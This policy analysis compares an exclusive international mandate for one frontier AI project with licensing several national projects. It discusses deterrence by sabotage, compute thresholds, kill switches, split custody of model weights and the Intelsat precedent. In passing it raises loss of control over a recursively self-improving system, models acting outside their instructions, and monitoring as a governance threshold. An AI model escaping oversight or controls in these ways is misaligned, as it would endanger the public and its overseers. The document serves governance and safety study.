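# One internationally authorized AI project or several licensed national projects

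## What the authorizing states have to decide

A frontier project is an organized effort, public or private, to train AI systems at or beyond the highest level of capability reached so far. Governments can leave such projects alone, try to stop all of them, or agree on which ones may go ahead. In the third case, an authorizing body makes the decision. This body is either the group of states itself or an institution that it sets up. It can grant an exclusive mandate, which authorizes one frontier project and forbids all others, or run a licensing regime, which authorizes several and binds them to the same rules.

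At the end of 2026, companies do the frontier AI work, most of it in the United States. Chinese models are only months behind, according to *ABD ve Çin arasındaki yapay zeka yarışı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. No authorizing body exists. The United Nations has launched a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, and the United States and China have agreed to hold their own talks, but none of these can permit or forbid a training run.

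### Why states would authorize a project at all

The best-known argument that leads toward authorization starts from the threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The paper warns of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, and especially of reaching it quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. In its example, an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace is copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year.

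A government that sees a rival start such a project has reason to fear that the rival may lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dictate terms to other states. That gives the government a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think it has the means. It can begin with espionage, then use insiders or hackers to tamper with training data, then openly attack cooling and power systems, and finally strike the data centres with missiles. Burying the data centres would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and would not keep out hackers or insiders. So a state has to expect sabotage as soon as one capable rival finds its project too dangerous.

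Sabotage on suspicion could hit ordinary businesses, since a data centre that serves a chatbot to consumers may be hard to tell from one that trains a new system. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage as leverage for inspections, so that they can separate destabilizing projects from ordinary business. An authorization goes further by marking a project that the other parties have inspected, or can inspect, and have agreed to leave alone on stated conditions. By implication, it also marks every unauthorized frontier project as a permissible target.

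*Superintelligence Strategy* does not propose an authorizing body. It comes closest in its conclusion, which mentions a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" that could go ahead during a period of growth and détente, with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of benefits. The paper leaves open whether one project or several would carry it out, which the drafter of an authorization has to decide.

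If the MAIM argument is right that one alarmed rival is enough to bring on sabotage, an authorization protects a project only against the states that joined in granting it. An American project authorized by thirty friendly governments but not by Beijing would be as exposed to Chinese sabotage as one with no authorization. The authorizing states therefore have to include at least every state that could seriously damage the project.

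Some doubt that the threat works. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, tests the scheme against the usual conditions for deterrence and finds that the line rivals must not cross is too unclear to monitor. AI systems that write software gradually become AI systems that do AI research, so a state can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a fight. The argument for inspections is also circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. Sabotage may also only cause a delay, since developers can restart from the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges within its reach.

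Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that most projections have a recursion taking months or years, which leaves time to act, and that deterrence tolerates vague lines. They point out that nobody has taken down the American power grid, although Washington has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. The comparison seems weaker than they suggest, because everyone notices when a grid goes dark, while a company's gradual move into automated research happens on its own servers. Still, Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks between governments to sharpen the line, and MIRI wants to draw it earlier, at something outsiders can see, such as chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Both approaches would produce an agreed limit on what rivals will tolerate, and an authorization is one way to put that limit in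 writing.

A promise by states not to dominate each other would not make the authorized projects safe. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the United States and China could credibly make such a promise and still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons, and lose control of it. Both work at MIRI and favour building the capacity for a worldwide halt, which here means a body that authorizes no projects until someone can show that resuming is safe. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification cannot be enforced. The second objection applies equally to one authorized project or five, because states would also have to verify compliance with a licence.

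### What needs permission

Authorization needs a threshold: the level of training compute or capability above which development requires the body's consent. Compute is the easier one to write down. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in a training run measures the run's size. With invented round numbers, 100,000 chips that each perform $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), do

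$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 8.64 \times 10^6 \approx 8.6 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP.}$$

If the treaty sets its threshold at $10^{26}$, this run needs permission. A tenth of the chips would stay just below the threshold over the same 100 days but cross it over a year, so inspectors have to know the running time as well as the number of chips. The weakness of a compute threshold is in later training. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that a small amount of further training on an existing model is enough to reach a dangerous capability, and rivals could easily miss that training.

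A capability threshold ties the need for permission to the dangerous abilities themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that three capabilities should drive policy: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. They advise against using AGI (AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work) as the criterion, because abilities arrive unevenly and there is no clear point at which AGI has been reached. However, MIRI notes that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be, even in a narrow field such as finding software flaws. A project may therefore learn that it needed permission only after it has built the system.

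OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has proposed another threshold. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants the first industry-wide limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It would judge this partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. No government has adopted the proposal. A treaty could combine these types of threshold, using compute to decide who must apply before training and tests of capability or monitoring to decide who may continue afterwards.

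The permission also has to cover model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because anyone who copies them has the system without needing the chips or the training run that produced it. If a body authorizes one project and fails to prevent the theft of its weights, it in practice has two projects to deal with.

### One project, several, and the cases in between

The authorizing states can choose among five arrangements, ranging from tight to loose. The two tightest are forms of exclusive mandate. The first is a single guarded campus where every permitted frontier run takes place, and the second is one organization with several sites, such as a campus each in the United States, China and France under a common director. The other three are licensing regimes, which allow one project per bloc, one project per state or, most loosely, many companies under national licences, with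 Washington licensing four firms, for example, and Beijing three.

The line between a single project and several licensed ones is less clear than the definitions suggest. If the three campuses each train their own model and compare notes once a month, the organization is in practice running three projects. A workable test is whether one site can start a training run that the joint leadership has turned down. If it can, the drafter should count it as a separate project. Conversely, licensees that must share every result and get consent for every large run begin to resemble departments of one organization.

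People who argue about "a single project" often conflate the questions of how many projects there are, who controls each one, and whether private companies do the work. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, as the following arrangements show.

| Arrangement | Number of projects | Who controls them | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| American "Manhattan Project" for AI | One in the United States; rivals keep theirs | The US government | Researchers in a government compound |
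| International consortium | One in the world | Member states jointly | The consortium's own staff |
| International consortium with a contractor | One in the world | Member states jointly | A private company under contract |
| One project per bloc | Two or three | Each bloc, under common rules | Public laboratories or companies |
| National licences | As many as the rules allow | Each government, under common rules | Private companies |

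The most damaging confusion is between a single national project and a single international one. Hendrycks and colleagues group both under "monopoly strategy", though they note the difference. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested an American Manhattan Project for AI. The less-cited variant is a consortium modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states run together. The American project would try to win a race against other states, which have not agreed to stop. There would still be a Chinese project and perhaps others, and the American one would become a target that satellites can easily find.

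Barnett and Scher's assessment of a US national project helps separate the effects of having only one project from the effects of who controls it. They list centralized safeguards and limited proliferation as advantages, and an arms race and the breaking of international norms as drawbacks. The advantages come from having one project instead of many, so an international project should share them. The arms race comes from one state acting against the will of the rest, so the consent of those states would remove much of it. They also see a high risk of lock-in, meaning a harmful political order that nobody can undo. That risk would be harder to remove, because a single international project would still put the most powerful system under the control of one body, even if that body were a committee.

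Private companies could do the work under public control at every point in the table. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for American legislation on 30 November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline would have companies assess risks before they train advanced models, let the government block models it deems unsafe, and possibly impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor. This too is only a proposal, so a treaty that relied on national licences would depend partly on US law that does not yet exist.

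### An invented case with three projects

Suppose three projects apply to the authorizing body: an American one with 50 units of compute, a Chinese one with 30, and one with 20 run jointly by middle powers on the scale of Britain, France or Japan. The units don't represent a particular number of chips. The body can do several things with these 100 units.

- Under an exclusive mandate with pooling, one international project receives all 100.
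- If the mandate goes to the American project and nobody pools, 50 units do frontier work and the owners of the other 50 have to find something else to do with them.
- A licensing regime without a cap leaves the projects at 50, 30 and 20.
- If the middle powers join the Americans and each bloc gets one licence, the split is 70 to 30.
- A licensing regime that caps every project at 20 units gives three equal projects and frees 40 units for other uses.

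These invented numbers give China and the middle powers larger shares of computing power than they really have. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays estimates by the research organization Epoch AI, puts the American share of new AI computing power at about 72% between 2022 and June 2026, and at 78% for the first half of 2026. China received less than 10% over the whole period. For total capacity, TRT Haber gives the United States about 75% and China 14%. The invented split is useful because the American project is exactly as large as the other two together, so pooling, capping and changes of alliance all make a visible difference. Any result that depends on an American lead of 5 to 3 over China should be recalculated at 5 to 1 or 7 to 1.

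### What a good design has to achieve

Racing means cutting safety work or skipping pauses to avoid falling behind a competitor. The relevant quantity is the lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability. If the American project finds a fault in its system and wants to stop for three months, the question is whether the design lets it stop without losing first place to the Chinese project.

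The risk of accidents and theft depends on how many teams train dangerous systems, how many places hold the weights, how well each team works, and whether anyone independent can catch its mistakes. For states to verify that others are keeping the agreement, inspectors have to monitor authorized projects and find unauthorized ones.

Concentration of power means that a small group gains control that others can no longer check or reverse. It can happen inside a single international project or inside one licensed national project that pulls far ahead of the rest. Acceptance means that the states that could sabotage or ignore the arrangement would sign it and stay in. In the invented case, the American government has to give up some of its lead, and the Chinese government has to believe that the Americans will do so.

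## Drafting a mandate for a single project

Most proposals for a joint AI laboratory would not forbid other frontier projects, so they are not exclusive mandates. Many are called "CERN for AI". CERN's member states pooled money and expertise to do physics on a scale that none of them could have reached alone, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute. Other countries remained free to build their own accelerators.

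RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts visions of a CERN for AI into five concepts and finds no consistent view of its form, function or purpose. The phrase usually means a shared research centre. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, for example, proposes a European institution for trustworthy AI with a computing budget of €30–35 billion over three years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites CERN and Airbus as precedents for a partnership of middle powers. In the hypothetical case of three projects, this partnership would be the project with 20 units, and the American and Chinese projects would continue.

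There are exceptions. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses the phrase for merging the frontier efforts into a single project. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, uses it for the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would have a real monopoly. Because the name doesn't show whether a project would have a monopoly, a drafter has to look for the clause that forbids other frontier training.

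### Two texts to work from

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one highly secure facility, supported by many states, be the only place in the world where anyone develops advanced AI. It leaves aside the politics and the legislative details. Miotti used *Taking control*, which he first wrote for the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and a draft treaty to fill in some of the gaps.

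The other text comes from *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. He calls his plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. Below, "Intelsat" alone means the satellite consortium. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong and offers them to give others something definite to criticize. Forethought's *An international AGI project* introduces the plan as work in progress. It describes the core idea as the United States running the project from day to day, with the other countries getting real influence over a few decisions.

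| Clause | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | All advanced AI training elsewhere in the world | Members stop frontier training; non-members that continue lose AI-related trade |
| Threshold | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{27}$ FLOP |
| Legal form | Treaty institution with its own researchers | Organization with shareholders, which hires AI companies |
| Membership | Open to every state | Nine founders; others may buy in |
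| Funding | Member states, with no formula | 52% US, 15% other founders, 10% states in good standing, 23% for sale |
| Data centres | One neutral site | Half in the US, half in other founding countries |
| Weights | Inside an isolated facility | Encrypted and split among the founders |
| Release | Vetted results for all signatories | Paid access; profits follow equity |
| Duration | No end date | Until five years after AGI, or 2045 if that comes sooner |

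### The ban and the threshold

Hausenloy and colleagues would enforce the ban through cloud companies. Each signatory government would order the providers in its territory to block any training run above the limit. The authors think this needs no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of their customers' runs. It works against developers that rent their computers, but not against an army or a company with its own data centres. For the longer term, Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose a register of advanced chips, and export controls on chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment against states that stay out or cheat.

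The draft treaty in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would require each state to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit, for both civilian and military purposes. This breadth is useful because a ban on training alone would let a state run a stolen model. But the draft makes no exception for MAGIC, so it would ban the consortium too. Miotti's *Taking control* includes the exception, forbidding development above the limit to everyone "except MAGIC". Anyone who copies the treaty has to add this exception and decide what happens to models above the limit that companies already possess.

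MacAskill's plan is inconsistent about whether members may train frontier models outside the project. In the summary, members agree to ban all such training. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix allows a member to train above the threshold if the organization approves and inspectors can check that the new model will not be able to automate much of AI research. The organization could therefore license as many outside projects as it liked, which would turn the mandate into a licensing regime without a treaty amendment.

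MacAskill's list of "major decisions" that need a two-thirds majority includes neither approving outside runs nor changing the threshold. Under his rules the United States, which holds a majority of the votes, could make both decisions alone. The other founders might object that an approval counts as "enforcement", which is on the list, but it would be safer to add both decisions by name.

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000. The 100,000-chip cluster from the previous section performs $10^{20}$ useful operations a second, so it would cross MAGIC's threshold in less than three hours and MacAskill's in about 116 days. Miotti described $10^{24}$ FLOP as about the size of ChatGPT in 2023, so a mandate with that threshold would now cover many models in ordinary commercial use. A threshold of $10^{27}$ FLOP would let companies keep most of their business, but they could also do a great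 deal of work just below it.

Both proposals allow for the compute threshold to change as algorithms become more efficient. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it over time, and Miotti wants the states to review it every year in Geneva. Both proposals also include a second, lower threshold above which developers must accept regulation, which Miotti sets at $10^{21}$ FLOP.

A threshold can also fail because of how its terms are defined. Miotti's treaty counts only 32-bit operations, but developers commonly train in 16-bit arithmetic or less, so a company could argue that such a run doesn't count. The treaty also forbids AGI regardless of compute, defining it as human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. A lawyer could argue that systems now on sale meet that definition. MacAskill sets a much higher threshold of AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks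 more cheaply than human experts.

### Ownership, membership and money

The project has to have legal capacity. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971), which made Intelsat a permanent organization, has a short article that would serve as a model. The article lets the organization conclude agreements with states, make contracts, hold property and go to court.

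MAGIC would employ its own scientists. Miotti would also have it set the ban's threshold and the lower threshold, and certify the national regulators who supervise development between them. The only developer allowed above the ban's threshold would then set the limits on its potential competitors, so a drafter may prefer to have a separate body set the thresholds. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single centre could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, as an alternative. The network would still be one project if the consortium made the final decision on every large training run.

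Under Intelsat for AGI, one or more existing companies would do the work. MacAskill mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organization would own the resulting models and other intellectual property, and could transfer them to a company only by a two-thirds vote. Using existing companies would spare governments from building a laboratory from nothing, but the project would depend on the contractors' staff.

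The proposals differ most on membership. Hausenloy and colleagues want the United States and China among the sponsors and an early promise that every country can join. Many countries would take part in the ban, but only candidates screened for expertise, security and conflicts of interest would have access to the research. MacAskill proposes nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. Intelsat faced the same difficulty. The government in Taipei withdrew in 1976, and Beijing joined the next year.

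MAGIC's ban therefore depends on nearly universal consent. MacAskill's coalition would start without that consent and hope that a large lead and control of the chip trade give it a monopoly in practice. Until China accepts, his project would lack the consent of the state best able to sabotage it. Non-members that stop frontier training would count as "in good standing" and receive shares and access to the models, but this offer does not by itself oblige anyone to stop.

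MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost \$1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. Under the funding clause of Intelsat for AGI, the United States would owe \$520 billion of a budget that size, and the other eight founders would owe \$150 billion between them (about \$19 billion each if they divide it evenly). Later buyers, including companies, which get no votes, would have to provide \$230 billion. The last \$100 billion corresponds to the shares for states in good standing, half of which go out equally per country and half by population. The draft treaty does not settle who pays for these shares. If the recipients pay nothing and the others cover the gap in proportion to their holdings, the American bill rises to about \$578 billion.

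Each Intelsat member's investment followed its share of the traffic, so investment shares changed as other countries used the satellites more. MacAskill's proposal fixes the founders' shares in the treaty, which suits Washington but would make the split harder to defend if most of the customers turned out to live elsewhere.

Funding also commits the project to a pace. MacAskill would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise be. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner in exchange for a lead long enough to allow pauses. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to start with systems at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and move to more capable ones only after it finds designs whose limits people can prove. A mandate needs a purpose clause that specifies which plan to follow, because otherwise staff under pressure to show results will choose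 for themselves.

### Data centres and weights

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a site in a neutral country such as Singapore, because it is stable and has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. They would cut sensitive systems off from outside networks, limit each scientist's access to part of the work, monitor scientists' private lives, make leaks punishable by prison, and bar departing staff from similar projects. These measures would protect the model weights from outsiders and employees, but much less from the host government, which controls the local police and power grid.

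MacAskill worries about a host that is also the strongest member. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, where electricity is cheaper than in most of the other founding countries and easier to expand. To stop Washington from seizing the data centres once AGI exists, he would give the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches. He does not say when a founder may use one. If any of the nine can do so at will, even a small member like New Zealand can stop any training run, but if they must vote first, they may act too late. Miotti uses "kill switch" differently, for emergency machinery, with regular drills, that can halt dangerous training or withdraw a deployed model anywhere.

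Custody of the weights follows the same logic. "If technically feasible", MacAskill would encrypt them, give a part to each founder, and allow decryption only if two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agree. One way to do this is to split the decryption key into nine pieces so that any six restore it but any five give no information about it. This works well for a copy in storage, but protecting a model in use is harder, because the chips have to work with the decrypted weights and whoever controls the building may find a way to reach them. Washington might object that six other founders could unlock the weights without its consent.

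His summary includes kill switches, split weights and a requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree to major decisions. The draft treaty in the appendix specifies where the computing power must be located but omits all three. A mandate based on the appendix alone would lack most of the protection against an American takeover.

### Release and duration

Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first products to be scientific results from narrow systems, such as medical discoveries. Copying these costs almost nothing, so every signatory could have them once MAGIC had checked them for danger. MAGIC would also vet research methods before sharing them, even with signatories, because a technique that gets the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest existing models far more capable. General-purpose systems would come later, and only if MAGIC judged them safe enough.

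Under Intelsat for AGI, deploying a model and publishing its weights would each need a two-thirds vote. States in good standing could buy access, and investors would take profits in proportion to their shares. MacAskill leaves the safety tests to a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules requiring stronger safeguards for more dangerous abilities, which the members would adopt later. In *Taking control*, Miotti criticizes such policies because they allow development to continue until tests reveal a danger, whereas he wants developers to prove safety beforehand. His main complaint is about companies that write and enforce their own rules, so it is somewhat weaker when governments adopt the rules by treaty. Before the first training run, the mandate should still settle who has to prove what.

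MAGIC has no end date. Miotti would let the agency lift the general ban once it has compelling evidence that it can build and deploy superintelligence safely. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan from his group ControlAI, would require twenty years without superintelligence first. MacAskill wants an interim treaty that lasts until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first, with a committee of experts deciding, if necessary, when AGI has arrived. His definition of AGI is so demanding that the five-year period would start late. He also thinks that superintelligence may follow AGI quickly. In that case the interim rules would govern the most dangerous years, and states that accepted poor terms in the hope of better ones later could find that the important decisions had already been made. His draft also has no withdrawal clause. Intelsat let a member leave on three months' notice, which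 would be very short for a state with its own data centres.

### How Intelsat lost its monopoly

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how Intelsat went from a ban on regional systems to open competition in twenty years. The ban was part of the interim agreements for a single global satellite system, which the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed in August 1964. It held because the Americans controlled the rockets. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but gave up the idea because they lacked the technology, and in 1965 the US government prohibited launching communications satellites outside Intelsat from US soil. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 set up its own system, Intersputnik, which remained tiny. Armed forces had separate satellites all along.

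This technical advantage lasted a long time. Europe launched its first communications satellite 16 years after the first American one, and its first successful rocket for such satellites 21 years after the first American launcher. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly in international satellite communications for more than a decade. Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones, so a coalition without China could not count on a similarly long lead unless its controls on chips gave it the kind of advantage that rockets gave the United States. MacAskill's choice of founders therefore makes sense, though the factories that make the most advanced chips are in Taiwan.

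The interim agreements obliged the members to negotiate permanent ones. The United States wanted to keep the ban, but the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 mentioned a "single global commercial telecommunications satellite system" only as an aim in its preamble. Article XIV(d) replaced the ban with a duty to consult. A member that planned a separate system for international traffic had to inform Intelsat before building it, so that the assembly of member states could judge whether the new system would interfere with Intelsat's satellites or do the organization significant economic harm. The assembly could issue only non-binding recommendations.

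Separate systems followed. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and the United States did so in 1974. That same year, France and Germany launched a regional satellite, Symphonie, on an American rocket. European states founded the regional organization Eutelsat in 1977 and launched its first satellite in 1983. By then Europe had its own rocket, Ariane, so Washington could no longer enforce anything by refusing a launch.

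The United States was still sending all its commercial intercontinental satellite traffic through Intelsat when companies began seeking to compete with it. According to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, a law review article on the dispute, five companies applied to offer competing services to Europe or Latin America, and their pressure made the government reconsider its aims. In 1984 President Reagan permitted the competition. An AI mandate would probably face the same pressure from American companies that did not win the contract, which is another reason not to let one government alone approve runs outside the project.

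Competition also came from a technology that the agreements did not control. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988, and Intelsat lost its telephone traffic between fixed points to cables in the 1990s. For an AI mandate, the equivalent would be a training method that reaches dangerous abilities below the threshold. Intelsat also had to charge all countries alike, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries got the lower prices too, which made the system less attractive to its richest members. Intelsat for AGI would likewise share its profits with states in good standing, and would have less to share if rivals took the best customers.

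In 1998 Intelsat transferred five satellites to a new company that was to compete with it, and in 2001 it became a private company itself. The amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* says the satellites were transferred to increase competition. An intergovernmental body, ITSO, remained to make sure that the private Intelsat kept its public obligations. The contract left ITSO's budget to good-faith negotiation between ITSO and the company. ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) says that Intelsat refused to apply the agreed formula and chose a much lower sum, which leaves ITSO "hamstrung". That is one side's account, but leaving the budget to negotiation was plainly a weakness in the contract. If an AI project hires a company, or may one day become one, the treaty should set the supervisors' income and have the member states pay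 it.

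## Drafting licences for several national projects

Once Intelsat had dropped its ban, any member could launch its own satellites even if other members objected. A licensing regime for AI also lets several projects go ahead, but each needs permission first and must meet conditions afterwards. The drafter must decide who issues the licences, who holds them, how many to issue, what conditions they contain, and when a licensed project has changed so much that it counts as a new one.

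Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from the rules that individual governments had begun to write and extends them step by step to an international agency and a treaty on chips. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of those rules, the executive order that made American companies report their largest training runs.

### Who holds the licence

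The obvious licence holder is the company that trains the model. Belfield estimates that international rules need to cover only 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, so the licensing body could deal with each of them and suspend one without punishing its competitors. But a company can't promise that its government's army won't train its own model, and it can't let foreign inspectors in if its government refuses them visas.

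If the state holds the licence, it answers for everything on its territory, including military projects, and it can move its allowance from one company to another. But if one of four American companies hides a training run, suspending the American licence also stops the other three, so the licensing body would hesitate to suspend it.

A state can also hold the licence on behalf of named companies. The government then vouches for access and for its armed forces, while each company is responsible for its own tests and security. The body can strike one company off the list or, in a serious case, withdraw the whole licence. This seems the best form for most states because striking off one company is a penalty small enough to use. It suits the middle powers' joint project less well because several governments back that project. The state that hosts the data centres could hold the licence, with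 the others responsible for their own staff and for any copies of the weights they keep.

### How many licences, and what counts as a new project

Cost will limit the number of projects to some extent. Belfield cites a projection that by 2030 a developer could do a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It would take tens of millions of top-end chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, which few organizations could afford.

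A cap on each project does little if a state can license as many projects as it likes. In the invented case, suppose that the body caps every project at 20 units and lets each government decide how many companies to license. Washington could then comply without switching off any chips, by dividing its 50 units among three companies as 20, 20 and 10. The drafter therefore has to fix the number of licences per state or apply the cap to the state as a whole.

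Splitting is only one way to get a new project without applying for a licence. A licensed company might open a second laboratory whose director can start training runs that headquarters has refused, and by the test suggested earlier that laboratory is a separate project. Two licensees might combine their allowances to train a model together, so the whole run should count against each of them. A company without a licence might take a licensed model and train it further. If only the added compute counts, the run will look small, so the treaty should also count the compute that went into the original model. When one licensee buys another, the buyer should have to apply again rather than inherit the second allowance.

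### The common rules

Once a project exceeds the threshold for needing a licence, a cap limits how much compute it may use, either in a single training run or in total. Suppose the largest permitted run takes 3,000 unit-days, meaning one unit working for 3,000 days or any equivalent combination. The American project can finish it in 60 days, the Chinese one in 100 and the joint one in 150. All three may build equally large models, but the American project can do six such runs a year and the joint project only two. Capping total compute would remove that advantage, but it would also limit the compute available for serving customers, unless inspectors can tell training from serving.

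*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit training by FLOP, track chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. The agreement is meant to halt dangerous progress, not to license projects, but a drafter could borrow its training limits. According to the proposal, these limits would become less effective as development methods advance. A FLOP cap therefore needs regular review, like the threshold of an exclusive mandate, and probably a backstop such as an obligation to stop if a model proves able to do AI research on its own.

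In Belfield's sequence, a developer would first notify the regulator of a large training run. Later it would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators do. Eventually it would need advance approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Independent evaluators would test the model during and after training. Before release, the regulator could demand more tests, safeguards or training.

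This last check covers only models that the developer deploys. A company might keep its best model for its own research, and the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear would happen there. The licence should therefore also require a test before a project uses a new model to help develop its successor.

**Security.** RAND grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5. When Belfield wrote, no company met SL3, which would probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Stopping a hostile state requires SL5, and he thinks companies may need help from their national intelligence agencies to reach it. That complicates an international licence, because American intelligence officers guarding a laboratory would reassure the US government, but China would not want them near its inspectors in the same building. The licence can set the required level and let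 each government choose who helps, provided that the helpers have no say over what inspectors see.

The licence must list the incidents that a project has to report, such as stolen weights, a model that acts outside its instructions, or an undeclared training run, and say who receives the reports. Telling every licensee at once would help them avoid the same accident, but it would also show rivals where the project is weak. A reasonable compromise is for the project to report confidentially to the licensing body, which warns the other licensees once the project has fixed the fault.

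The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would not replace such reports. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that the channel has no enforcement or verification, and classes it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control.

Belfield would begin with reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, then add remote checks, and only later send inspectors. The inspectors could check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment, which would protect trade secrets. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its secrets. Belfield also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, took thirteen years from its founding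 to agree its model rules for inspections. If the main use of AI licences is to spare projects from sabotage by suspicious rivals, inspectors would have to be there from the start, though they might still miss a determined cheat.

The simplest rule for controlling pace is a schedule that raises every project's cap at the same time, perhaps once a year. Another is a waiting period before a model may help to build its successor, as in Amodei's outline. The most difficult rule would stop all projects when one of them finds something alarming. For the talks between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggested that the two governments define the "genuine security threat" that would make them slow down. It also wanted a working group to compare how each side uses tests and restrictions for this purpose.

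A lagging project would be tempted to report a danger if doing so could stop the others indefinitely, because it could use the time to build data centres. But if nobody could stop the others, a project that found a real danger would have to pause alone. A report could instead trigger a provisional stop for every project, lasting perhaps two weeks and lapsing unless the body's own evaluators confirm the danger. This would deal with both problems, but only if the evaluators can work that quickly.

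### What the American and Chinese experts proposed

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The proposals described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* concern what armed forces do with AI, not who may train it, though the headline might suggest inspected laboratories and chips controlled like uranium.

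Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two governments could use the same words for different degrees of machine autonomy. He also wants a military hotline, so that one side can tell the other that an odd AI operation was accidental or is still under investigation.

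These ideas could supply a licence with a list of forbidden uses and a procedure for reporting incidents between states. The hotline is the weaker part. The Straits Times notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A licence could avoid this delay by requiring the project to report directly to the authorizing body within a fixed time. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

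### Licensing each project or certifying each regulator

The authorizing body can license projects itself, examining each application, sending its own evaluators and inspectors, and withdrawing the licence if a project breaks the rules. Or it can certify national regulators, who license the companies in their own countries. States that hold a certificate then refuse to trade in chips or AI services with states that don't.

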